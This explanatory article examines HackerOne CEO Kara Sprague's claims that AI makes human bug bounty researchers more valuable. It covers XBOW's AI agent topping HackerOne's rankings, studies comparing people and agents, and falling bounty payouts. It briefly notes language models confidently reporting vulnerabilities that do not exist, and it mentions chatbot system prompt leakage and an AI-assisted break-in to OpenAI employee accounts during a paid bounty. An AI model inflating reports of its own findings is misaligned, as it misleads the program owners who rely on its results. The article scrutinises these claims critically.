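# Kara Sprague on AI-assisted vulnerability discovery and "bionic" hackers

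## Who is Kara Sprague, and how did an AI agent top HackerOne's rankings?

Kara Sprague has been chief executive of HackerOne since November 2024. HackerOne, a company in San Francisco, runs bug bounty programs, which are standing offers by organisations to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities in their systems. A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do something the owner did not intend to allow. Security researchers, or ethical hackers, look for these flaws with permission and report them. Sprague came from F5, which sells software for running and protecting applications, where she was chief product officer and ran a business with $1.3 billion in annual revenue. Earlier, she held leadership roles at the consultancy McKinsey and engineering roles at Oracle and Hewlett-Packard, according to HackerOne (2024). HackerOne's income depends on organisations that want outside researchers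 to test their systems. It also sells penetration tests, which are hired attempts to break in, carried out by its own AI agents. It calls this product Agentic PTaaS (penetration testing as a service). So when Sprague argues that customers need both people and machines, she is arguing for most of what HackerOne sells.

Sprague's central claim is that AI makes human researchers more valuable. Sprague says that machines take over finding routine flaws, which lowers the bounties for them, while people working with AI find the flaws that matter most to the affected organisation. *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026) argues that this should last because a model run a hundred times produces variations of one kind, whereas thousands of independent people start from different places. But Sprague has become more guarded about how long it will last.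 In a 2025 interview with CRN, *HackerOne CEO*, Sprague expected ethical hackers to keep a central role "even on a 10-year horizon". When Zorz (2026) asked how long people would keep their edge, in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, Sprague would not name a date.

About seven months into Sprague's tenure, an AI agent called XBOW took first place in HackerOne's US ranking, providing an early test of the claim. The significance of this result depends on what the ranking counts.

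### How a report earns money and points

Suppose a researcher finds that an online shop pays the same refund twice if a customer files the claim from two browser windows at once. Security people call this a business logic flaw because the weakness is in how the process is designed, though each piece of the shop's code may work as written. The researcher checks the shop's policy on HackerOne, which lists the systems open to testing and the kinds of flaw the shop wants reported, then submits a report with the steps to reproduce the double refund.

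The next step is triage, in which HackerOne's staff and its AI system, Hai, check whether the report is real, new and serious, and send it to the people who can fix the flaw. Hai filters out noise and, as Sprague told CRN, gives customers a confidence score for each new report. If someone has already reported the flaw, the triager closes the report as a duplicate. Accurate reports that need no action are closed as "informative", and those that fall outside the program or describe no real flaw are closed as "not applicable". Our researcher's report passes, so the triager marks it "triaged". The shop's engineers fix the refund process, the report becomes "resolved", and the shop pays a bounty based on the flaw's severity. If the shop had run only a vulnerability disclosure program, which accepts reports but usually pays nothing, the researcher would probably not have been paid.

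The researcher also earns reputation points, which HackerOne introduced about a decade ago because program owners were receiving too many bad reports. According to HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, on average only 19% of the reports submitted to a program described real vulnerabilities, and in some programs only 6% did.

Under the current rules on HackerOne's *Reputation* help page, every researcher starts with 100 points. A triaged or resolved report adds 7 points, an informative one adds nothing, a "not applicable" one subtracts 5 and spam subtracts 10. A duplicate can add 2, add nothing or subtract 5, depending on what it duplicates and when it arrived. A bounty adds another 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with that program's average payment. Four accepted reports with bounties in the lowest band therefore earn 68 points, while one accepted report with a bounty in the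 highest band earns 57. A researcher who files hundreds of modest but valid reports will overtake one who files a few severe ones.

HackerOne also publishes two averages that a high volume of reports cannot inflate in this way. HackerOne's *Signal and Impact* defines Signal as average reputation per report, on a scale from −10 to 7, and Impact as average reputation per bounty, from 0 to 50.

### XBOW's climb

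XBOW is the name of both a startup and its product. Oege de Moor, who earlier created the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, founded the company in January 2024. Within a year, it was trying its agent on HackerOne's programs.

In February 2025, HackerOne formally admitted hackbots, a term that usually means AI agents that look for vulnerabilities largely on their own. The announcement, *Welcome, Hackbots* by co-founder Michiel Prins, also applied the word to AI assistants. It required hackbots to follow each program's policy, made their operators responsible for them, and let those operators collect bounties like anyone else. Hackbots were not to run fully autonomously "yet", and a human expert had to investigate and confirm every finding before submission. By the time of the announcement, XBOW already ranked eleventh in the United States, with 65 reports since the previous September,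 20 of them critical.

On 24 June 2025 XBOW announced in *The Road to Top 1* that its agent had reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking. In August it announced that the agent had also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter. In that announcement, *XBOW on HackerOne*, the company's head of security, Waisman (2025), wrote that the ranking had answered XBOW's founding question of whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one. He said XBOW would stop pursuing the ranking and work instead with customers who wanted to test software before release, though it would still use HackerOne to try out experimental features.

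### How the agent worked

The company had first tested the agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles solved by retrieving a hidden piece of data. It then ran the agent on 104 scenarios of its own, and after that on open-source software whose code the agent could read. On HackerOne, the agent had to test real sites from the outside, without access to their code.

HackerOne's programs cover hundreds of thousands of potential targets, so much of the work came before any hacking. XBOW first used language models and some manual curation to read the programs' policies, many of which software cannot easily parse. This failed at least once, and a program that did not allow automatic scanners removed XBOW. Software then expanded each listed domain into its subdomains and scored the resulting sites on factors such as whether they were behind a firewall, whether they had a login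 form, how many of their addresses responded and what technology they ran on.

Large organisations tend to keep many near-copies of a site, such as test versions, and a flaw in one is likely to recur in the others. XBOW grouped these copies by comparing screenshots and by comparing their content with SimHash, which gives similar documents similar fingerprints. The agent could then focus on targets that differed from one another.

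The agent then searched for flaws by trying attacks on each site and watching the response. Language models can confidently report vulnerabilities that don't exist. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who led the work at XBOW, told an audience there were good reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". To address this, XBOW used a validator, an automated check that a reported flaw can really be exploited.

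Cross-site scripting is the clearest example. A site has this flaw when it puts text from an outsider into a page without making it harmless, so the browser of anyone who opens the page runs the text as code. To confirm a suspected case, XBOW's validator opens the page in a headless browser (a browser that a program controls, with no window) and checks whether the agent's code ran, so nobody has to rely on the model's own claim. According to the abstract for XBOW's conference talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025), having a conclusive check at the end lets the agent make any number of attempts. A wrong guess uses some computing time but never reaches a program owner.

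Not every validator is that strict. According to XBOW's June post, some use a language model themselves, which seems slightly at odds with Dolan-Gavitt's advice. The method also works better for some flaws than others. A validator for the double refund would be much harder to write, because the check would have to account for the shop's intention to pay only once. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, made a similar point in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, saying that the flaws such agents find vary widely in impact but are all fairly easy to test for and to confirm with a program.

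### What became of the submissions

XBOW put its total at nearly 1,060 submissions and published how they stood in June 2025.

| State of the report | Number |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New | 33 |
| Pending review by the program | 125 |

These add up to 1,044, close to the stated total. Counting resolved and triaged reports as accepted gives 433, or about 41% of all submissions. A fairer measure excludes the 158 reports still awaiting a decision, which makes the accepted share 433 of 886, or 49%. By XBOW's own account, most of the triaged reports had gone to vulnerability disclosure programs that acknowledged the problem but did not fix it, so calling those reports "accepted" is generous. Only about one submission in eight had led to a fix.

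The same post's claim that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real security issue cannot be right as written, because the post also lists 245 reports that program owners or XBOW closed as informative or not applicable, and 158 that were still open. The same passage says XBOW had reported "thousands" of validated vulnerabilities, which does not fit a total of 1,060.

The 49% understates XBOW's accuracy, because a duplicate is usually a real flaw that someone else reported first. Adding the duplicates brings the share to 72%. XBOW explains that many of the "informative" reports came from programs whose policies exclude certain classes of flaw or flaws in other companies' software, so the agent may have found real flaws that those programs did not want reported. The error rate among decided reports was 4% if only the "not applicable" reports were mistaken, and 28% if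 all the "informative" ones were mistaken too. De Moor's figure, a false-positive rate between 0 and 10% depending on the type of flaw, is plausible on these numbers but does not match the "zero" in the title of the conference talk.

XBOW also reported how program owners graded the severity of its findings from the preceding 90 days: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. Two thirds were medium or low. The 885 graded reports are about twice as many as programs had accepted in total, so many of them must have been duplicates, informative or undecided. XBOW did not say how many of the 54 critical reports programs accepted.

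### How autonomous was it?

In its June post, XBOW calls the system "fully autonomous" and says it needs no human input, but people helped interpret the program rules. De Moor told CyberScoop that someone also has to give the agent a starting address and sometimes login details. He added that when a task takes more than 100 attempts, the engineers treat it as a sign that the model needs adjusting. XBOW's security team also reviewed every finding before submission, as HackerOne required.

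The description fits the middle of the process, from the starting address to the validated exploit, and that is still a remarkable stretch for software to cover alone. What remains unclear is how much the final review contributed. If the reviewers only glanced at each report to satisfy the policy, then the results in the table are the agent's. If they held back weak or dull findings, the results belong to the agent and its reviewers together, and the agent's unaided record would look worse. XBOW's post does not give the number they held back. (HackerOne was no stricter with the phrase: in October 2025 a press release from HackerOne credited "fully autonomous" agents with more than 560 valid reports.)

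### Cost, impact and the split rankings

Although XBOW ranked first, de Moor told CyberScoop that the agent had so far earned less in bounties than it cost to run, and expected cheaper computing to change that. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026), an essay by a former security researcher who is building a competing company, put the bounties on XBOW's profile at less than $40,000 since February 2024. Professional bounty hunters make well above that, according to the essay, which also notes that XBOW led in reputation and never claimed to lead in earnings. The essay repeats a colleague's estimate that about 90% of XBOW's score came from cross-site scripting. That estimate deserves less weight than the earnings figure because it is second-hand and most of XBOW's reports are not public, but it is what one would expect from a system built around validators.

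Prins, speaking for HackerOne, told CyberScoop that tools of this kind "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact. He said a loophole in a workflow is very hard to find without understanding what the application is for. Prins put XBOW's score at around 17, which must be its Impact average, judging by the scale. A bounty somewhat below a program's average earns 15 points and one above it earns at least 25, so a score of 17 suggests that most of XBOW's bounties were a little below average.

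De Moor disputed that XBOW's finds were simple and promised examples of more complex bugs. XBOW had already found a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks remote-access product, which affected more than 2,000 machines. That flaw shows the agent could find something serious, but it does little to change the averages. Based on the published numbers, Prins's description of the typical XBOW report looks right.

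Other researchers complained instead that a funded company with a staff was competing against individuals. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, Prins accepted the point and promised separate rankings, while praising validators as a possible remedy for false reports. HackerOne then began ranking individuals separately from companies and other collectives. In HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, the interview that announced the change, Prins summed up the company's outlook as "The future is bionic". HackerOne uses "bionic hacker" to mean a human researcher who uses AI to extend their work. The split makes later rankings harder to read as a contest between people and machines. According to the essay on startups, much the same freelancers topped the platforms' rankings in early 2026 as before XBOW, but by then HackerOne was ranking companies separately and XBOW had stopped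 trying to top the rankings.

Ranking first helped XBOW raise more from investors than it had earned in bounties. XBOW (2026) cited the ranking in March when announcing $120 million of new funding at a valuation above $1 billion, and Chowdhry (2026), in *XBOW*, reported another $35 million in May, some of it from XBOW's own customers. The company now sells continuous testing to large enterprises. It has also moved well beyond cross-site scripting. In August 2026 its researchers, directing AI agents that ran on a public OpenAI model, took six days to combine three previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser into one working attack. Google fixed the flaws and paid its top reward of $250,000. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), the agents searched the code and drafted the attack, while the researchers chose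 the targets, challenged the results and decided which pieces to join. XBOW counted about $40,000 in AI charges for the six days, excluding the months of preparation. The reward was more than six times the amount the essay found on XBOW's HackerOne profile.

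## Do researchers using AI find more than people or machines alone?

HackerOne made the "bionic hacker" the theme of its annual report in October 2025, about three months after XBOW reached the top of the US ranking. In HackerOne's announcement (2025), Sprague said that these researchers, who use AI "to enhance their hunting abilities", were "driving the discovery of security issues at unprecedented scale". HackerOne wrote in the report, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025), that the gap between automation and human testing was closing "not because humans are being replaced, but because they are evolving with AI". In the July 2026 essay, Sprague wrote that "this was never AI or humans" and that the strongest security pairs the two. In November Sprague told Zorz that "AI makes the crowd model stronger" and that people keep "an advantage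 in judging what a vulnerability means for the organization".

The 2025 wording implies that researchers with AI find more than researchers without it, which could be true even if an agent working alone beat both. The July essay depends on a stronger claim, that a person and an AI together find things the AI would miss by itself. A customer deciding whether to keep paying people needs to know whether that is true. A proper test would give the same targets to people without AI, AI without people, and the two together. Each of the main experiments leaves out one of these groups or adds it as an afterthought.

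### Flaws that depend on what a process is for

Sprague told Zorz that AI is good at finding familiar types of flaw at scale but less reliable when the weakness depends on how a business operates, such as a refund process that someone can abuse or an approval that someone can bypass.

Suppose a company requires a manager to approve any purchase above $5,000. An employee requests $4,900, which the software accepts automatically, and then edits the request to $9,000 before the order goes out. The software doesn't check the amount again. Unlike cross-site scripting, this flaw has no standard sign for a validator to look for. The server receives an ordinary edit from a logged-in user with permission to make edits. The edit exposes a vulnerability only because the company meant the limit to apply to what it finally pays. At another company, where a manager reviews every order before payment, the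 same behaviour might be harmless.

One weakness in this argument is that companies write down much of what they intend. A model that reads the purchasing policy can infer that nobody should be able to avoid the limit, then try the edit. The argument works better for unwritten rules that only employees know, but an outside researcher can't see those either. So it explains why business logic flaws are hard to find, but is less useful for predicting whether a person or a machine will find them first.

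### Shared blind spots

Sprague's other main argument is that running one model more times adds less variety than adding people. If each run has an independent 5% chance of finding a certain flaw, the chance that a hundred runs all miss it is below 1%. But if the model finds the same 5% of flaws on every run and never finds the rest, because nothing in its training leads it to look there, its average success rate is still 5% and the later runs find nothing new. Real models fall somewhere between these cases. Sprague thinks they are close enough to the second for variety among people to matter, and that switching models only partly helps, since developers train them on similar data. The essay gives no measurements of this.

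Sprague argues in the essay that capable attackers will look for exactly the flaws that everyone's models miss. This limits the comfort defenders can take from knowing that attackers who use the same models will have the same blind spots. Sprague said in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity* that HackerOne's testing agents can find what adversaries using such models would find, only sooner.

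The essay also applies the idea to code review. If one model writes, reviews and approves a piece of code, the review is not an independent check, because the model is likely to repeat its own mistake. This seems right, but Sprague accepts "a different model, a different method or a different mind" as independent, so a company could meet the requirement with a second model and no person.

The best evidence on variety comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the AI security company Gray Swan AI. They gave ten professionals up to ten hours each on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. As Sprague would predict, the group found far more than any one member did, with 49 distinct vulnerabilities in total and no more than 13 per person.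 Most participants found the same two, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people.

The researchers also ran AI agents on the same network, including ARTEMIS, which they had built to divide the work among sub-agents and check each finding before submitting it. They scored the professionals and the agents on the difficulty and severity of their findings. The better of two ARTEMIS versions cost $59 an hour to run and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its eleven findings were valid. The abstract compares $18 an hour with $60 for a professional, but the $18 is for the other version, which finished in the middle of the field with 55% of its findings valid.

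The people and ARTEMIS each missed weaknesses that the other found. Eight of the ten people found a way to take control of Windows machines through a remote-access web page. ARTEMIS missed it because it works by typing commands and struggles with graphical interfaces. Six people broke into a server-management device that had a modern web page, but none got into an older one, because their browsers couldn't load a page with such outdated encryption. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in with a command-line tool that could skip the browser's check.

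These results suggest that a person and an agent would do well together, though Lin and colleagues did not test that. When they gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found each at least once. The agent apparently had trouble noticing where to look. A person might help with that, but whoever wrote the hints already knew the answers. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, and the sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests.

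An older comparison found little benefit from variety among testers. *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (De Moor, 2024) describes how five professionals spent 40 hours on 104 web security puzzles that XBOW attempted in 28 minutes. XBOW and the best professional each solved 85%. All five professionals together solved 87.5%, so the other four added very little. The company was testing its own product, and again no group combined people and AI. Variety probably helped more on the university network because people testing a real network have to decide where to look, while everyone solving a set of puzzles is looking for the same flaws.

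### What HackerOne's figures measure

Researchers have taken up AI. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, 70% said they used it in their work, and HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can't Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* calls that whole group "bionic hackers," regardless of how much AI each person uses. In spring 2026, Sprague told McKinsey that nearly 90% of HackerOne's researchers used frontier models, the most advanced ones. Use has also risen at Wordfence, a company that runs a bug bounty program for WordPress software and asks researchers whether they used AI. According to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share of reports for which researchers said yes rose from 16% in late 2025 to about 66% the following spring. Wordfence pays the same either way, so researchers had little reason to lie.

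HackerOne's survey of 408 active researchers in summer 2026 comes closer to Sprague's argument (HackerOne, 2026). In it, 68% said AI had pushed them toward more complex bugs with higher bounties, and 72% named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category. These answers show what researchers do and believe, but not how well they perform with or without AI. The sample also excluded anyone who had already given up bug hunting because of AI. Researchers would also report more business logic flaws if AI had made those flaws easier to find, which is nearly the opposite of Sprague's explanation.

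HackerOne's figures on hackbots do measure results. Williams reports in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that hackbots made more than 1,100 submissions in the period the 2025 report covers. Nearly half, about 560, were valid, and 78% of the valid ones were cross-site scripting. That concentration fits Sprague's view of what agents were good at in 2025. The figures don't show whether people did better, since Williams gives no valid share for human researchers over the same period. They also don't strictly measure machines alone, because HackerOne required a person to confirm each finding.

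In 2025, HackerOne reported a 210% rise in valid "AI vulnerability reports" over one year, and in 2026 it reported a 222% rise over two years. Both figures count flaws *in* AI systems, whoever found them, so they don't measure how much researchers find with AI's help. One of the fastest-growing types in the 2026 report is system prompt leakage, where a chatbot reveals its operator's hidden instructions. If HackerOne counted the same way both times, the number hardly grew in the second year. It seems likelier that the method of counting changed.

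### Experiments with people and AI together

In November 2025 Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, ran a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. According to SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), 120 teams used AI agents under human oversight and 958 used no AI. Across the whole field, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others, but among the top 5% of teams the ratio fell to 1.69, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. The best team without AI still solved more challenges than the best team with it. The 1.69 ratio is probably the fairer comparison, because large open contests attract many teams that barely take part.

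The contest supports the weaker claim, that AI helps skilled people. Hack The Box's Marketos told MSSP Alert that the gains "were not automatic" and that the strongest teams had experienced people directing the AI and checking its results. Teams also chose whether to use AI, so the ones that did may already have been stronger. No agents competed without human oversight, so the contest can't show what the people added.

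Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied a 24-hour university capture-the-flag contest with 17 new challenges. They gave the 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, an AI assistant, and also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 possible points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It took about four hours and used $95 in AI charges.

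Most of the human teams therefore did worse than an agent on its own, even though many of their members had access to the same models. Part of the reason, judging by the chat logs, is that participants often pasted in a whole challenge and told the assistant to solve it. They typically ran the commands it suggested within half a minute and rejected fewer than 1% of them, so in effect they were passing messages between the model and the computer. Participants with more experience using AI succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with little.

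Tang and colleagues then asked the developers of the best agent to retry the five challenges it had failed, this time watching the agent and stepping in. The agent solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700 and put it first. On one of them, it had wasted its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen on a machine without one. A person told it to study the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to search the code more widely.

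This is the most direct support for Sprague's stronger claim, since the same agent did better with a person than without one, but the evidence is limited. Under the contest's scoring, the extra 800 points must have come from one easy challenge and one medium one. The helpers were the people who knew the agent best, and nobody gave the agent another unaided attempt for comparison. Two of the obstacles, the missing screen and the blocked file, came from the test setup and had little to do with reasoning. The $250,000 Chrome attack in August 2026 also lacks a comparison, because nobody ran XBOW's agents without the researchers who directed them.

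### After Mythos

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities. Sprague told McKinsey that this was a "step change" because models could now "build effective exploits that chain multiple vulnerabilities together", so that even unskilled attackers could target critical flaws. This is somewhat at odds with the November interview, where Sprague still said that AI was less reliable at combining several harmless-looking behaviours to take over an account. The two tasks are similar but not identical, since a chain can start from known flaws.

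Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partners have used its models since April to look for software flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities by July. Glasswing found more in about four months than HackerOne's researchers did in the year to June, when HackerOne counted 92,194 valid reports across its whole platform. The comparison is rough, because the two efforts searched different software and Anthropic relied on a survey of partners. It also doesn't show how much the partners' own security staff contributed.

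Many of these flaws look serious. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined 300 publicly listed vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Glasswing and counted 180 of critical or high severity. A year earlier, two thirds of XBOW's findings had been medium or low. Attackers had exploited only two of the 300, but they exploit few vulnerabilities of any origin. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, cites Google's figure that 0.23% of all vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026 were exploited.

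Google also found that half of the vulnerabilities it thought AI had discovered let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Its researchers caution that this is largely because people often point the agents at sensitive infrastructure. Even so, the finding exposes a weak step in Sprague's argument, where she treats routine flaws and unimportant ones as much the same. For example, an AI agent found that a BeyondTrust remote-access product would run an outsider's text as a system command without requiring a login. This type of flaw is familiar, but attackers were using this one within four days of its disclosure.

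Finding a serious flaw may not take an advanced model or a skilled person. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience used two free models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in WPIDE, a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 installations that lets administrators edit and run code on their sites. An attacker could cause a logged-in administrator's browser to make changes the administrator didn't intend. An outside security firm confirmed the flaw within a day.

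Most of the skill in this case came from the AI. Otto wanted software that people used but that thousands of experts had not already searched. Google's Gemini suggested what kind of plugin to look at and then what to search for in the code, and Otto followed its directions without at first knowing what the terms meant. Otto chose the plugin, ran the steps and reported the result. The case is good evidence that a person with AI can do what the same person could not do alone, but poor evidence that people improve on what AI can do, because a more autonomous agent could probably have done Otto's part too. It is also only one success, and people rarely publish their failures. In the university contest, 85% of participants with no experience of either security challenges or AI solved at most one challenge. The flaw Otto found was of a well-known type, so the case doesn't contradict what Sprague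 says about business logic.

Sprague concedes much of this. In the July essay, Sprague grants that models can now find vulnerabilities and chain them without help, but argues that what they look for "still traces the shape of what they were trained on". In November, besides declining to say when people's advantage would end, Sprague said that researchers would have to keep adapting as models improve. Sprague expects that understanding the organisation, assessing what a flaw could do to it and recommending what to fix will remain "a substantial part of the work". In 2025 Sprague had told CRN that researchers bring creativity and diversity of thought "that machines just can't replicate today". The newer answer puts more weight on judging flaws than on finding them, which makes it easier to defend in light of results like Glasswing's. It is also a weaker argument for hiring outsiders, since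 a company's own staff usually know better than a freelance researcher what the company most needs to protect.

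## What does AI do to bug bounty pay and to the researchers who earn it?

In the spring 2026 interview with McKinsey, Sprague predicted "a much higher premium" on complex, high-impact flaws and lower payouts for simple ones that AI can handle alone. In November Sprague told Zorz that researchers would find it harder to earn money from routine findings, because programs have less reason to pay for reports of bugs that automated tools find easily.

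The reasoning is that companies pay bounties for flaws that are scarce. If a company pays $500 for a cross-site scripting flaw and a scanner can find the same flaw for $20, the company has little reason to keep offering $500. Researchers can lose income even if the bounty stays at $500, because usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. If five people run similar tools and find the flaw in the same week, each earns $100 on average. Lee (2026), who runs triage at HackerOne, writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that several researchers often point AI code scanners at the same open-source software, which leads to more duplicate reports.

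The other half of the forecast, that complex flaws will pay more, doesn't follow from their becoming scarce relative to routine ones. For their price to rise, programs also have to want them more, or shift money from routine flaws, and AI has to remain bad at finding them. Google's $250,000 payment for XBOW's Chrome attack fits the forecast on price. But agents did much of that work in six days, and if many teams learn to do the same, attacks like it will stop being scarce too.

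### What the payout totals show

Payouts to researchers through HackerOne are rising. "If AI were pushing researchers aside, payouts would be falling," Sprague wrote in the July 2026 essay. HackerOne's programs paid researchers $81 million in the year to June 2025, according to its *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026*, and the company reports $89.1 million for the following year. Sprague puts the first half of 2026 at more than $47 million, up more than 25% on a year earlier, and told Zorz that payouts grew even faster in the third quarter.

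The timing supports Sprague's case. If payouts in the first half of 2026 were up by about a quarter from a year earlier, they came to roughly $37 million in the first half of 2025. Subtracting each half from its annual total leaves about $44 million for the second half of 2024 and $42 million for the second half of 2025. So, assuming HackerOne counted the same payments each time, payouts were flat or slightly down until the end of 2025, and all of the year's growth came in early 2026. Lee dates the surge of AI-driven reports to the same period, in February 2026.

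But growth in total payouts doesn't show that most researchers are earning more. Suppose 100 researchers earn $10,000 each, or $1 million in total. A year later, ten of them have built good AI tools and earn $90,000 each, while the other 90 earn $4,000 each. The total has risen by 26%, about what HackerOne reported, even though 90 of the 100 researchers have lost 60% of their income. Sprague concedes in the essay that the growth "isn't evenly shared" and says that those pulling ahead do work the models cannot, but she gives no figures for how many are ahead or by how much.

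Some of the money also goes to companies. *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty* (Waqas, 2026) reports that Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to help exploit flaws at OpenAI, take over employee accounts and reach an internal code repository. The $6,500 looks modest for access to OpenAI's internal code, if high-impact flaws are supposed to earn higher bounties. HackerOne's total presumably also includes payments to the operators of hackbots. Payouts also don't account for researchers' costs. A researcher who now pays for frontier models may keep less even while earning more in bounties, and XBOW's agent at first cost more to run than it won.

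The annual reports show almost no rise in the average payout either. Dividing payouts by valid reports gives $954 per report in the year to June 2025 and $966 the following year, a rise of about 1%. Pay may have changed little, or complex flaws may now pay more and routine ones less, with the two changes roughly cancelling out. The count of valid reports probably includes some from unpaid disclosure programs, so the true average bounty is higher. HackerOne put it at $1,090 in 2025.

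Microsoft's figures are more useful on this point because they include the number of people paid. *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, or about $35,600 each. Abdullahi also describes participation as growing, so AI does not seem to have reduced the number of people who earn something, at least at Microsoft. The average is a poor guide to what a typical researcher makes, because a few very large payouts could raise it and Microsoft runs one of the richest programs in the industry.

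### More reports, most of them still invalid

According to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*, HackerOne received 46,947 reports in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, and about a quarter were valid. Sprague told McKinsey that the valid share had held steady. AI slop (plausible reports written with AI that describe no real or reproducible flaw) had been a problem, she said, "but that's not what we're seeing now".

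Sprague and the program owners who complain of a flood of reports can both be right. If a program used to receive 1,000 reports a month, 250 of them valid, then 76% more reports with the same valid share would bring it 1,760, of which 440 would be valid. That is 190 more valid reports and 570 more invalid ones. Sprague can point to the 190 extra flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first, though somebody still has to fix them. The triage team also has to rule out the 570 extra invalid reports, which at half an hour each takes 285 hours, or nearly a month's work for two people.

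The valid share may not have stayed at a quarter. A quarter of March's reports is about 11,700, but HackerOne counted 92,194 valid reports for the year to June 2026, an average of under 7,700 a month. If every month from February to June had looked like March, the seven months before would have averaged only about 4,800, a third below the previous year's rate. It seems more likely that the valid share fell after March, or that many of the spring's reports were still waiting for a decision when HackerOne did the count. In the November update, Lee says that the ratio of signal to noise "is improving", which would fit a dip in the spring, but gives no figure.

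Report volume has kept rising since, and Lee reports that the third quarter of 2026 was HackerOne's busiest, with 130% more reports than a year earlier. HackerOne has roughly kept up by hiring triagers and handing work to AI agents. In October it triaged about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier and validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours.

### How programs responded

Most of the programs that stopped paying were for open-source software, where anyone can download the code and run a model over it. Lee confirms that the surge affected public programs more than private ones, and hit those covering open-source code harder still.

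Curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026 because of a flood of reports, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). *curl security moves again* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), by curl's lead developer, says the project moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, decided within weeks that the move had been a mistake, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without offering rewards.

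People kept reporting vulnerabilities to curl after it stopped paying for them. In another post on daniel.haxx.se, the developer writes that the quality of the reports is "way higher than ever before" and that handling them takes up almost every working day. Each one involves checking the claim, writing a patch, working out when the bug entered the code and drafting a public advisory. Perhaps the slop came from people who only wanted the bounty, and they left when it ended. But better models arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from ending the rewards. Either way, curl now gets detailed reports for free, which is a problem for anyone hoping to be paid for them.

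HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that pays for flaws in widely used open-source software, stopped taking new reports in late March. Privacy Guides says it stopped because AI had sped up discovery so much that the people receiving the reports could no longer sort and fix them all. In May, HackerOne cut the fund's rewards. According to *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards* (Lyons, 2026), a medium-severity flaw that used to earn $1,843 now earns $297, and the reward for a critical one fell by more than 75%. At least one researcher received the new rate for a flaw reported months earlier that had been waiting in the fund's backlog.

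These cuts are the clearest price evidence against Sprague's forecast, and they come from Sprague's own company. If the market were separating routine flaws from important ones, the critical reward should have fallen much less than the medium one. The cuts probably reflect the limited budget of a shared fund. When valid reports rise by 76% and the budget stays the same, the average payment has to fall by 43%, however good the reports are. Unlike a large company defending its own products, a fund for other people's software mostly can't choose to pay more for a critical flaw.

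Around the start of October 2026, even Google stopped paying for some open-source flaws when it stopped accepting reports about its products through its open-source bounty program. Martin (2026), in *Google stopped paying for tails*, quotes Google's reason, a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and says Google plans an update in early 2027. TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026) adds that the company's reviewers could not keep up. Google's complaint can be consistent with Sprague's steady share of valid reports. If three quarters of a program's reports were invalid, its operator could fairly emphasize either the steady valid share or the invalid majority.

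GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, split its bug bounty program into a public and a private one after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026) in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. Antipov (2026) writes in a Russian news report, *Найдёте уязвимость — получите вдвое меньше*, that the new rules took effect on 27 July 2026 and halved rewards. He adds that researchers can still earn $30,000 for a single flaw, but that this is no longer open to everyone, which presumably means it is limited to the private program. Two people could therefore receive very different sums for finding equally serious flaws in GitHub. GitHub now pays partly for researchers it can trust, whom it treats as scarce.

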